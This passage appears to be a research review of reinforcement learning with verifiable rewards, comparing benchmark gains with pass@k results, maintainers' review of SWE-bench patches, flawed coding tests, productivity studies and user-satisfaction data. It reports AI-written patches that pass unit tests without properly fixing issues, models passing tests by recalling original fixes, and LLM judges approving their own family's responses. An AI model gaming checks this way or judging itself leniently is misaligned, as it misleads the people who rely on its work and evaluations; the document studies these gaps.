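Learning the format of a test may still account for some of the gain in mathematics. Lyu cites an experiment in which Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for putting an answer in a box, whether or not it was correct. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 13.8 points, about half as much as with a reward for correct answers. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) let every model practise on a benchmark's questions, without the answers, before testing it. According to Lyu, the gap between fine-tuned models and their base models then largely disappeared. Memorising the questions doesn't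 explain this, because models scored about the same on practised and held-back questions. But the practice was a form of reinforcement learning, so the base models may have learned more than the format.

### One attempt or many

Researchers often report how a model does when it can try a question several times. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, which is ordinary accuracy. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

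$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a benchmark has two problems. Before RLVR, a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 10%. Afterwards it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

| Average over both problems | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 20% | 45% |
| pass@4 | 55% | 50% |
| pass@20 | 94% | 50% |

The trained model is more than twice as accurate as the original model on the first attempt. With four attempts, the original model does better, and with twenty it nearly always solves both problems.

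### Whether RLVR adds new solutions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

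Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, but adds no new ones, and that it narrows the range of problems the model can solve. As evidence, they report that the starting models already assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' reasoning. By contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs could extend the range of problems a model could solve.

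A model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K questions, those that a model got right less than 5% of the time. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. They found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every unit test.

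Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, think lucky guesses matter much more. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using DAPO, and counted an attempt as successful only if the answer and the reasoning were correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems appeared after Qwen2.5-32B's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and the AMC 2023 competition, where the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts. RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

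Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward that ignores reasoning could improve it. Let $p$ be the share of responses with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer, and $\beta$ the chance that faulty reasoning does. For a large group of responses whose rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\text{correct reasoning: }\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\qquad\text{faulty reasoning: }\frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

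For example, suppose 40% of responses reason correctly, and correct reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time, while faulty reasoning does so 30% of the time. The average normalized advantage is then about +0.72 for responses with correct reasoning and −0.48 for those with faulty reasoning. Training therefore favours correct reasoning, as it does any quality that isn't rewarded directly but tends to accompany correct answers.

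In practice, many faults remained despite this pressure. Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, and after 180 steps the model got most of the easier training questions right almost every time. A substantial share of its responses to these questions still contained flawed reasoning.

Both sides have limited evidence about reasoning. Yue and colleagues read solutions to only a few dozen problems. Wen and colleagues relied on an 8-billion-parameter language model to judge the reasoning, although they had it judge each response several times and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Their main comparison covers only one trained model. A model that fails to solve a problem in 1,024 attempts might also still solve it in 10,000.

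RLVR doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through training on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. The pass@256 gain is about three problems out of 128, so it is weak evidence that the range widened, but there was no sign that it narrowed.

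### The value of a better first answer

Most people ask a question once and read one answer, so they benefit from a higher pass@1 even if Yue and colleagues are right. In the two-problem example, their chance of a correct answer rises from 20% to 45%. The original model's 94% after twenty attempts helps them only if they can tell which of the twenty answers is correct. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to measure its practical value.

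Many attempts are useful when there is a way to choose among them. A programmer with good unit tests can keep the first solution that passes. Without such tests, a product can collect many answers and return the most common one.

RLVR can make this kind of voting less accurate. *Adapter Thickets* (2026) compared four models before and after RLVR, using 160 responses to each question. RLVR raised pass@1 on all four, by 0.7 to 9.7 points. But the accuracy of the majority answer fell by 1.7 to 4.8 points on three of them and stayed about the same on the fourth. The trained models' errors were more alike, so a wrong answer was more likely to win the vote. For the same reason, someone who asks a trained model again to check an answer may be more likely to see the same mistake.

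### Small tests, unequal budgets and leaked questions

Some reported gains are smaller than the variation between two runs of the same test. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the random seed could move a model's score on the 2024 AIME by as much as 15 points. Running the same model on a different computing cluster moved its score by up to 8 points.

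They then retested many published models under the same conditions, averaging ten runs for each AIME exam and three for MATH-500. The table shows accuracy before and after reinforcement learning for four of these models.

| Starting model | Trained model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Open-RS1 | 28.7 → 28.9 | 22.3 → 21.3 | 84.9 → 85.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 | 84.9 → 87.8 |
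| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 | 64.3 → 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open Reasoner Zero | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 | 64.6 → 83.9 |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Most other models trained from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B also gained little, though DeepScaleR was a clear exception. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, which may have left it less room to improve. Models trained directly from base models improved much more, by 15 and 19 points on MATH-500 in the table.

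Oat-Zero improved on the 2024 AIME but not on the 2025 one, and Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret results like this as overfitting to older tests. Each test has only 30 problems and the scores were low, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Open Reasoner Zero gained about 16 points on both tests, so some RLVR gains carry over to newer problems.

Hochlehnert and colleagues found more consistent gains from supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces than from RLVR. But at least two of the fine-tuned models were trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with RLVR, so RLVR may have contributed to their gains.

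Comparisons can also be unfair when one model gets more attempts. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, researchers often report pass@k for the trained model while giving the base model far fewer attempts. In the two-problem example, comparing the original model's pass@1 with its own pass@4 would show a "gain" of 35 points without any training.

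Leaked questions are harder to correct for. If a test's problems and solutions were in a model's pretraining data, RLVR might make the model recall them more reliably, which would raise its score without making it better at new problems. Wen and colleagues could not tell whether the MATH-500 and AMC problems were easy for Qwen2.5-32B or whether it had memorized them, because they did not know what was in its training data. A leak can also hide a real improvement by raising the starting model's score.

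Even when no test questions have leaked, the training questions may resemble them so closely that a high score is weak evidence of ability on other problems. Researchers found that models trained by reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training questions scored nearly the same as models trained directly on its test questions, so the benchmark can measure little further progress. The methods still performed poorly when the problems changed in kind or difficulty, as users' problems often do.

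### Gains that remain

Format explains much less of the gain in at least one larger model. For Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO, Lyu attributed 2% of the reported gain to format, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The base model already boxed nearly all its answers when asked, so it had little left to learn about format. This result comes from only one pair of models, and the difference could be due to the model's size, its training recipe or the base model.

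Random variation cannot explain the largest gains either. DeepSeek-R1-Zero gained 62 points on the 2024 AIME, far more than the differences Hochlehnert and colleagues saw between runs.

The audits here cover open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most are much smaller. Their findings cannot explain a large gain by a frontier model on new, private problems. A format gain occurs only if the earlier model gave the right answer in a form the extractor missed, and a model cannot have memorized a problem that was never in its training data.

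## Expert review of code that passes its tests

Software is one of the few fields where we can compare the training signal, the benchmark and the user's own standard on the same piece of work. Developers can use unit tests to reward a model during RLVR and to score it afterwards, while a project's maintainers decide for themselves whether the code is good enough to keep. On sites such as GitHub, contributors propose changes in pull requests, and maintainers can merge them, request revisions or close them.

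### What the tests check

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has 500 problems from twelve open-source Python projects. Each comes from a real pull request that resolved a reported issue, usually a bug. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the procedure. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests, and writes a patch. A program then runs two sets of tests on the patched code. Tests in the first set failed before the original fix, so passing them is evidence that the patch solves the problem. Tests in the second set passed before the fix and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything. The patch gets credit only if every test passes.

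Unit tests cannot distinguish between two patches that behave the same way. A patch can pass even if it duplicates a function the project already has, ignores the project's naming conventions or leaves the documentation out of date. It can also pass if it rewrites a whole function to fix one line, as models trained with RLVR sometimes do. Maintainers care about these things because they will have to read and change the code later.

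The tests also check only some of the code's behaviour. SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the original contributor changed, and Brand and Denain cite research in which some AI-written patches broke other tests in the same project.

### An early comparison with human review

*Research Update* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with human review on a small scale. METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average to resolve. The model passed the maintainers' tests in 38% (±19 points) of its attempts. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 attempts by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge.

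| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Except for missing functionality, the problems were about as common in passing attempts as in failing ones. If the same were true during training, rewarding only correctness would make these problems neither more nor less common. But only four attempts passed, which is far too few to settle this.

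To resolve one issue, the model had to write a function that cuts a string by visible characters, so that an emoji counts as one. Its function passed a thorough set of tests, but the model wrote its own code to count the characters when the project already had a function for that. It also added type checks that the reviewer considered redundant, and the pull request had gaps in its tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix the pull request.

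The estimated repair time across all passing attempts averaged 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original work took. Starting from one of these attempts might therefore still save a maintainer time, although the estimate excludes the effort of identifying which attempts were worth repairing. METR calls the estimates very rough.

The reviewers were METR researchers, not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards. The model also had only basic tools, and METR thought project-specific instructions might have helped. METR suggested that training on automatically scored tasks, as in RLVR, could make models better at such tasks than at work a program can't score, but the study didn't test this.

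### What maintainers would merge

For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx, and one the testing tool pytest. The patches addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues and came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

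The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written the patch. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection can reflect one reviewer's taste or a change in standards as well as a fault in the code.

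To allow for this, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7 points). The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 34.9 points.

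The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so some of the difference may come from how strict that person was, but all three projects showed a gap. The result was similar when METR counted any patch that maintainers considered at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so the gap can't consist only of patches that needed small final changes. About 85% of the human patches met that lower standard.

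Some conditions favoured the models. METR removed leftover debugging files from the patches and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a problem in every passing attempt in the earlier study. Other conditions made the review less realistic. The issues were old, and the maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks, although METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests.

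The maintainers rejected patches for three main kinds of reason:

- The patch did not properly fix the issue or contained a bug.
- It broke other code in the project.
- The code was poor, for example because it was verbose or did not follow the project's conventions.

Only the last of these is clearly a quality that unit tests ignore. The first two are failures of correctness, many of which better tests could catch. The 24-point gap therefore overstates the effect of rewarding only correctness, because part of it comes from measuring correctness badly.

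The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without fixing the issue properly. Claude 4 Opus's acceptance rate was barely higher, but many more of its patches failed only on code quality instead of failing the tests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models. So code quality can improve as test scores rise, but companies don't disclose enough about training to show why it did.

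METR also measured the gap by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by the maintainers. These estimates are less reliable than the merge rates because the benchmark has few long tasks. The evidence that the gap grew over time is weaker still. The adjusted merge rate rose more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 points a year, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that led the field on release.

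The agents had one attempt at each issue and could not revise a patch after feedback. A human contributor who had duplicated an existing function would usually be told by a reviewer and submit a corrected version. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and thinks that better prompts could fix many of the problems. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, also argues that capabilities are doubling every three to six months, so even a large gap could close quickly.

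### Evidence from real pull requests

The newest model in METR's study dates from September 2025. Later research has looked mostly at pull requests that people or agents submitted to working projects, where maintainers actually decided whether to merge them. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers merged 73.5% of AI-written refactoring changes, which reorganise code without changing its behaviour. Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from Pylint, a program that checks style and common errors, but they often also removed other warnings.

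*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that maintainers merged agents' pull requests faster on average than human ones, but left more comments on those from four of the five agents. Neither result is directly comparable with METR's, because contributors can revise a real pull request after comments, and developers may give agents easier tasks.

A merged change can still fail at its purpose. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined AI-written changes meant to make software run faster. Of 30 merged changes the researchers measured, 18 delivered the improvement and nine made no significant difference or made performance worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they provided no evidence that the change made the code faster.

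Maintainers sometimes reject code for reasons other than its quality. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), their reasons include incorrect fixes, bad code, changes of an unreasonable size and breaches of contribution guidelines. But some maintainers objected to AI-written code on principle or said only that a change looked AI-generated. Maintainers closed most of the pull requests without comment.

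In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human ones without further explanation, even when both had passed the automatic checks. The difference was largest for refactoring, where 146 respondents rated the AI-written change lower and 21 rated it higher. The reviewers' caution may be reasonable, since tests show little about whether refactoring has made code easier to read, but it may also be prejudice. METR's study is better evidence about the code itself because its maintainers didn't know who had written each patch, though they may sometimes have guessed.

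### Tests that reject correct work

Unit tests can also fail a patch that a maintainer would accept. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, not counting any flawed problems outside the audit. Brand and Denain had earlier put the benchmark's error rate at 5% to 10%.

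In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the solution that the issue did not specify. One issue asked that a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working patch fails if it uses another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One pull request to a mathematics library had fixed three issues. The benchmark describes only one of them but tests all three, so models often fixed only that one and failed.

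A model can sometimes pass a test because it saw the original fix during training. On one problem from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning trace included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A capable programmer who had never seen the project might write a good solution and still fail the tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

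OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation of it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents and a human researcher together judged 200 of these broken, and a separate review by five engineers per task found 249.

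Some of the faulty tests were too strict and others too lenient. The engineers judged that inadequate test coverage, which lets an incomplete fix pass, was the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The best reported score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task would score only 70%, so one that scored 80.3% must also have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, whether through an incomplete fix, a lucky guess or knowledge of the original solution.

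These audits complicate METR's comparison, which assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR checked this assumption with 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. But that sample was small and not random, and OpenAI deliberately chose problems that its model often failed. If the tests rejected more good patches than METR estimated, the true difference between the two scores would be smaller. The finding that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that *passed* would not change.

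If a developer used tests like these as a training reward, a correct patch with an unexpected function name would receive zero reward, just like a broken one. The model would learn to guess what the test's author had in mind, which would make it somewhat less useful to a user who only described the bug.

### Gains in paid programming work

Programming may still be where verifiable rewards have helped users most. In April 2026, Karpathy argued that people who judge AI by free chatbots and people who use the best models for professional work are talking past each other. In his example, quoted in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, OpenAI's free voice mode will "fumble the dumbest questions", while its best paid coding model can spend an hour restructuring an entire code base or find and exploit security flaws.

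The Decoder links the difference to RLVR, which suits code and mathematics better than writing or consulting. Karpathy had argued more generally in an earlier essay that "the more a task/job is verifiable, the more amenable it is to automation".

This argument is compatible with METR's results. A model can be far more useful than its predecessor even if maintainers would accept only half of its passing patches, because the predecessor may have solved few of the issues. Restructuring a code base is also real work that people pay for. But a free voice assistant and a paid coding agent differ in their models, tools and computing budgets as well as their tasks, so Karpathy's example cannot show how much of the difference comes from verifiable rewards.

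*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of practical gains. It studies a software company that in June 2025 set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer, and gave its staff AI coding tools without usage limits. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 at the end of the study period, or 2.09 times as many. The main estimate of the gain associated with AI use, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, was smaller, at 1.46 times.

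The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet such a target by dividing their work into smaller pieces. The number of new features and bug fixes per developer more than doubled. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change stayed about the same or declined. After merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. If much of that code had been broken, we would expect more bug fixes.

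However, the company had also changed how it reviewed code. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%. He and colleagues warn that the merge rate is weak evidence of quality when review has become more lenient. Reversals also have much the same limitation as unit tests, because developers may quickly undo a change that breaks the product but have less reason to undo a working change that is hard to read.

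Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the second figure was not statistically significant. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so the difference may be due to the technology, the age of the code, or both. The difference may help reconcile the company's results with METR's, since all three projects in METR's later study are long established and have many conventions for a newcomer to learn.

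### From more code to more software

More merged code doesn't necessarily give users more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted successive generations of AI tools. With all the tools together, the number of commits (recorded batches of code changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions that people can install) by 30%.

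Demirer and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the people who still have to review, test and release the code. They estimate that AI output and human effort have an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. As an illustration, let $A$ be the code that AI helps to produce and $H$ the human effort that follows, with equal weights:

$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 A^{-3}+\tfrac12 H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

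If both inputs start at 1, output $Y$ is also 1. Doubling the supply of code, $A$, raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%. Clearer code might ease this constraint by taking less time to review, but it would exist even if every AI-written patch were excellent.

The number of new apps also rose in several of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months rose in none of them. More of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The researchers could not tell whether these apps were poor or users had not discovered them yet. Their data also leave out software that companies write for internal use, where the benefits could be larger.

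None of these studies isolates the effect of RLVR. METR compared finished commercial models, which had gone through several kinds of training, and He and colleagues did not know which model each developer used. Demirer and colleagues compared types of tool, and found that gains also shrank with autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types. Autocomplete raised lines written by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%. GitHub launched its autocomplete tool in 2022, before laboratories widely adopted RLVR, so RLVR cannot be the only reason coding gains shrink before they reach users.

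## Feedback from people using AI assistants

Most people who use an AI assistant read its answer and then use it or ask again, without reviewing it as closely as a software maintainer would. In May 2026, the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that users noticed less improvement than the rapid rise in benchmark scores suggested. An office worker in their twenties told the paper that assistants seemed to organise material well but slipped in mistakes, so checking their work often took extra time. Lee Byung-kwon, a professor at Kyung Hee University, said that above a certain level, scores become less closely linked to consumer satisfaction. The article gave no data to support this, but researchers can partly test it using logs of real conversations.

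### Signs of dissatisfaction

*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,400 test cases taken from more than 70,000 logged interactions with a popular Chinese assistant, whose users had agreed to share their logs. Few people press a dislike button, since it doesn't help them finish their task. A sample of 40,000 conversations contained only 65 dislikes. The researchers therefore looked for other signs of dissatisfaction, and counted 10,337 repeated requests, 4,773 rephrased ones, 756 skimmed responses, 199 complaints and 187 dismissals.

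To detect skimming, they compared the time $t$ in seconds before the user's next message with the length $\ell$ of the response. They flagged a response if

$$\frac{t}{\ell}<0.15\quad\text{and}\quad t<30$$

If $\ell$ is in characters, the unit the paper uses for its other statistics, the rule flags a 100-character response when the user replies within 15 seconds, and any response over 200 characters when the user replies within 30 seconds. A language model then checked the flagged cases. Some mistakes probably remain, because a user who replies quickly may have found the answer in the first line, and a user who rephrases may have thought of a better question.

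The benchmark has three tasks:

- In UX Judge, a model reads 1,000 responses that drew positive feedback and 1,000 that drew negative feedback, and predicts which is which.
- In UX Eval, a model writes new responses to 4,900 requests for which the assistant's original response had drawn a dislike.
- In UX Recovery, a model replies to 500 users who have just complained.

Hong and colleagues used a reward model to predict whether users would have been satisfied with the new responses in UX Eval and UX Recovery, which no user saw. They trained the model on about 17,000 responses that had received explicit feedback.

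### What displeased users

The 2,000 cases in UX Judge give the clearest picture of what users liked and disliked.

| Reason for negative feedback | Share | Reason for positive feedback | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity or redundancy | 34.3% | Accurate answer | 17.4% |
| Incomplete task | 24.8% | Depth of knowledge | 15.4% |
| Misunderstood intent | 11.5% | Comprehensive detail | 13.7% |
| Factual error | 11.0% | Problem solving | 12.6% |
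| Unreliable information | 10.1% | Practical guidance | 12.1% |
| Other | 8.3% | Other | 28.8% |

Claude Opus 4.7 inferred a reason for each case; the users did not give these reasons. The researchers grouped the results and had people verify them.

Verbosity, which a reward based only on correctness doesn't penalize, was three times as common as factual error. Preference training can also make responses verbose, so this doesn't show that RLVR was the cause.

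Comprehensive detail was one of the main reasons these users gave positive feedback, so they did not simply want short answers. Responses that received negative feedback averaged 836 characters, only 12% more than the 748 for responses that received positive feedback. But the requests that led to them were a third shorter, at 26 characters compared with 39. People may be bothered more by a long answer to a brief question than by length itself.

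### Whether newer models satisfied more users

On UX Eval, the reward model estimated the share of each model's responses that would have satisfied the user. The table gives the results for four companies' models, from oldest to newest.

| Company | Predicted share of satisfying responses |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 34.7%, GPT-5.1 37.1%, GPT-5.2 30.8%, GPT-5.5 41.2% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 37.9%, Opus 4.6 44.3%, Opus 4.7 44.5% |
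| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro 50.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 57.1% |
| DeepSeek | V3 35.9%, R1 39.5%, V3.2 41.2%, V4 Pro 49.7% |

Newer models generally scored higher, but the trend was weak. Across 16 models, the correlation between release date and score was 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.85). When Hong and colleagues left out lightweight models, it was 0.48 and no longer statistically significant. GPT-5.2 scored about four points below GPT-5. With 4,900 requests, chance would rarely produce a gap larger than about two points. Claude Opus 4.7, which the researchers describe as a leading coding model, scored below DeepSeek V4 Pro. Hong and colleagues suggest that skill at complex tasks matters less to users who mostly want casual conversation or answers to common questions.

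DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.6 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model. This is evidence against the idea that heavy RLVR simply makes a model less pleasant to use, although R1's training also included preference rewards.

Raising the reasoning effort setting from low to high produced small, inconsistent gains on UX Eval. This is only indirect evidence about RLVR, because the setting changes how much a model reasons, not how its developers trained it. But it suggests that these users mostly needed something other than deeper reasoning.

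The researchers also read pairs of responses to the same request in which one scored well with the reward model and the other didn't. The opening sentence often made a difference. "You are right. What I said earlier was inaccurate" scored higher than a formal message thanking the user for the correction. Higher-scoring responses also worked out what the user had left unsaid and gave practical advice where others were overly cautious. All of these qualities would be hard to check with a program.

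### How far to trust the scores

The reward model's predictions matched users' feedback in 77.2% of the UX Judge cases. Three people with customer service experience judged samples of 50 cases and were right 66% to 74% of the time. Users' reactions are evidently hard to predict from the text of a conversation, and the reward model did about as well as one could expect.

Even so, its scores are more useful for ranking models than for estimating how many users each would satisfy. On UX Judge, it accepted 27.6% of the responses that had drawn negative feedback. If it made that error equally often on UX Eval and UX Recovery, a model that satisfied nobody would still score 27.6% on both. But GPT-5 mini scored 24.0% on UX Eval, and no model scored above 12.8% on UX Recovery, so the error rate must vary between tasks.

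The requests are also unusually hard, because the original assistant had already failed at each one. Nine models averaged 45.9% on them. Using the same reward model, Hong and colleagues found that those nine averaged 69.1% on AlpacaEval, 81.8% on WildBench and 84.1% on Arena-Hard. The models therefore probably serve people with ordinary requests much better than the UXBench scores suggest.

Most of the researchers belong to the team behind Yuanbao, Tencent's AI assistant, and they built the reward model from Tencent's Hunyuan 3. UX Eval doesn't obviously favour Tencent, since Hunyuan 3 Preview came tenth of the 26 models. But the reward model learned from Chinese users' feedback, and people elsewhere may have different tastes.

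More seriously, all 26 judges without this training were too generous on UX Judge. Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate, identified only 61.5% of the responses that drew negative feedback, and DeepSeek-V3 identified 11.6%. Some judges also favoured models from their own family. GPT-5.2 approved 78.3% of its own responses on UX Eval, a higher share than for any other model, while the trained reward model ranked GPT-5.2 second from last. Chat benchmarks that rely on LLM judges could therefore fail to detect that a model has become more tiresome to use.

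In a small test, five annotators compared responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 30 requests without knowing which model wrote each response. They preferred the response from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newer model, 73.3% of the time. This supports the view that users can notice progress, but the two models differ in size as well as age, so the test doesn't show how much people would notice from one release to the next.

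### Replying to a complaint

When a user complains, the assistant has another chance to help, but it often fails. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that more than 83% of conversations ended immediately after a poor reply. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on UX Recovery, with 12.8% of its replies judged satisfactory.

About 46% of the models' replies relied mainly on an apology, and another 29% on agreeing with the user. Fewer than 4% went straight to the correction. One of these began by giving the normal weight range for an 11-year-old girl, which the user had wanted. OpenAI's models tended to explain what had gone wrong, while the Claude models more often acknowledged the complaint and used some humour.

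DeepSeek-V3, one of the two lowest scorers, asked for clarification most often. Asking for missing information can make a model more useful at the start of a conversation, but someone who has just complained may find another question irritating. The researchers compared whole models, so other differences between them could also explain the scores.

### Ratings of search summaries

Inferring satisfaction from behaviour is unreliable, so Wang, Shi and colleagues asked users directly how satisfied they were in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026). They studied AI overviews, the generated summaries above ordinary search results. A commercial search engine showed users a short questionnaire under the overview, and about 5,400 people rated the overviews for 6,589 searches on a five-point scale.

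The researchers then had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, score the same overviews on several qualities. They also ran a laboratory study in which 31 participants made 554 searches. The table shows the correlation between each quality score and users' ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| Quality | Search engine users | Laboratory participants |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.32 | 0.23 |
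| Correctness | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Clarity | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Consistency | 0.20 | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.26 means that clarity scores account for about 7% of the variation in ratings. Users may still care about clarity, because the scores record what a language model considers clear. Correctness scores predicted ratings little better, although users presumably care whether answers are right. Both results show that a language model's quality scores are a poor substitute for asking the user.

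Users who gave a rating of 3 or lower also chose from a list of reasons, which included "Too Verbose" and "Not What I Wanted". Wang and colleagues describe one person who searched for a conference poster layout, viewed the overview for 43 seconds, and then searched for a two-column design and a colour scheme. This person chose "Too Verbose" but not "Not What I Wanted", so the overview was apparently relevant but too long. Wang and colleagues don't report how often users chose each reason, so it is unclear from the study whether verbosity is the most common complaint.

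The case also shows why behaviour is hard to interpret. UXBench treats a very quick reply as a sign of dissatisfaction, but here a long look at the page also accompanied dissatisfaction. Behaviour was still informative when combined with the query and the overview. DeepSeek-V3.2's predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with users' ratings when it had data on their behaviour, and 0.35 when it didn't.

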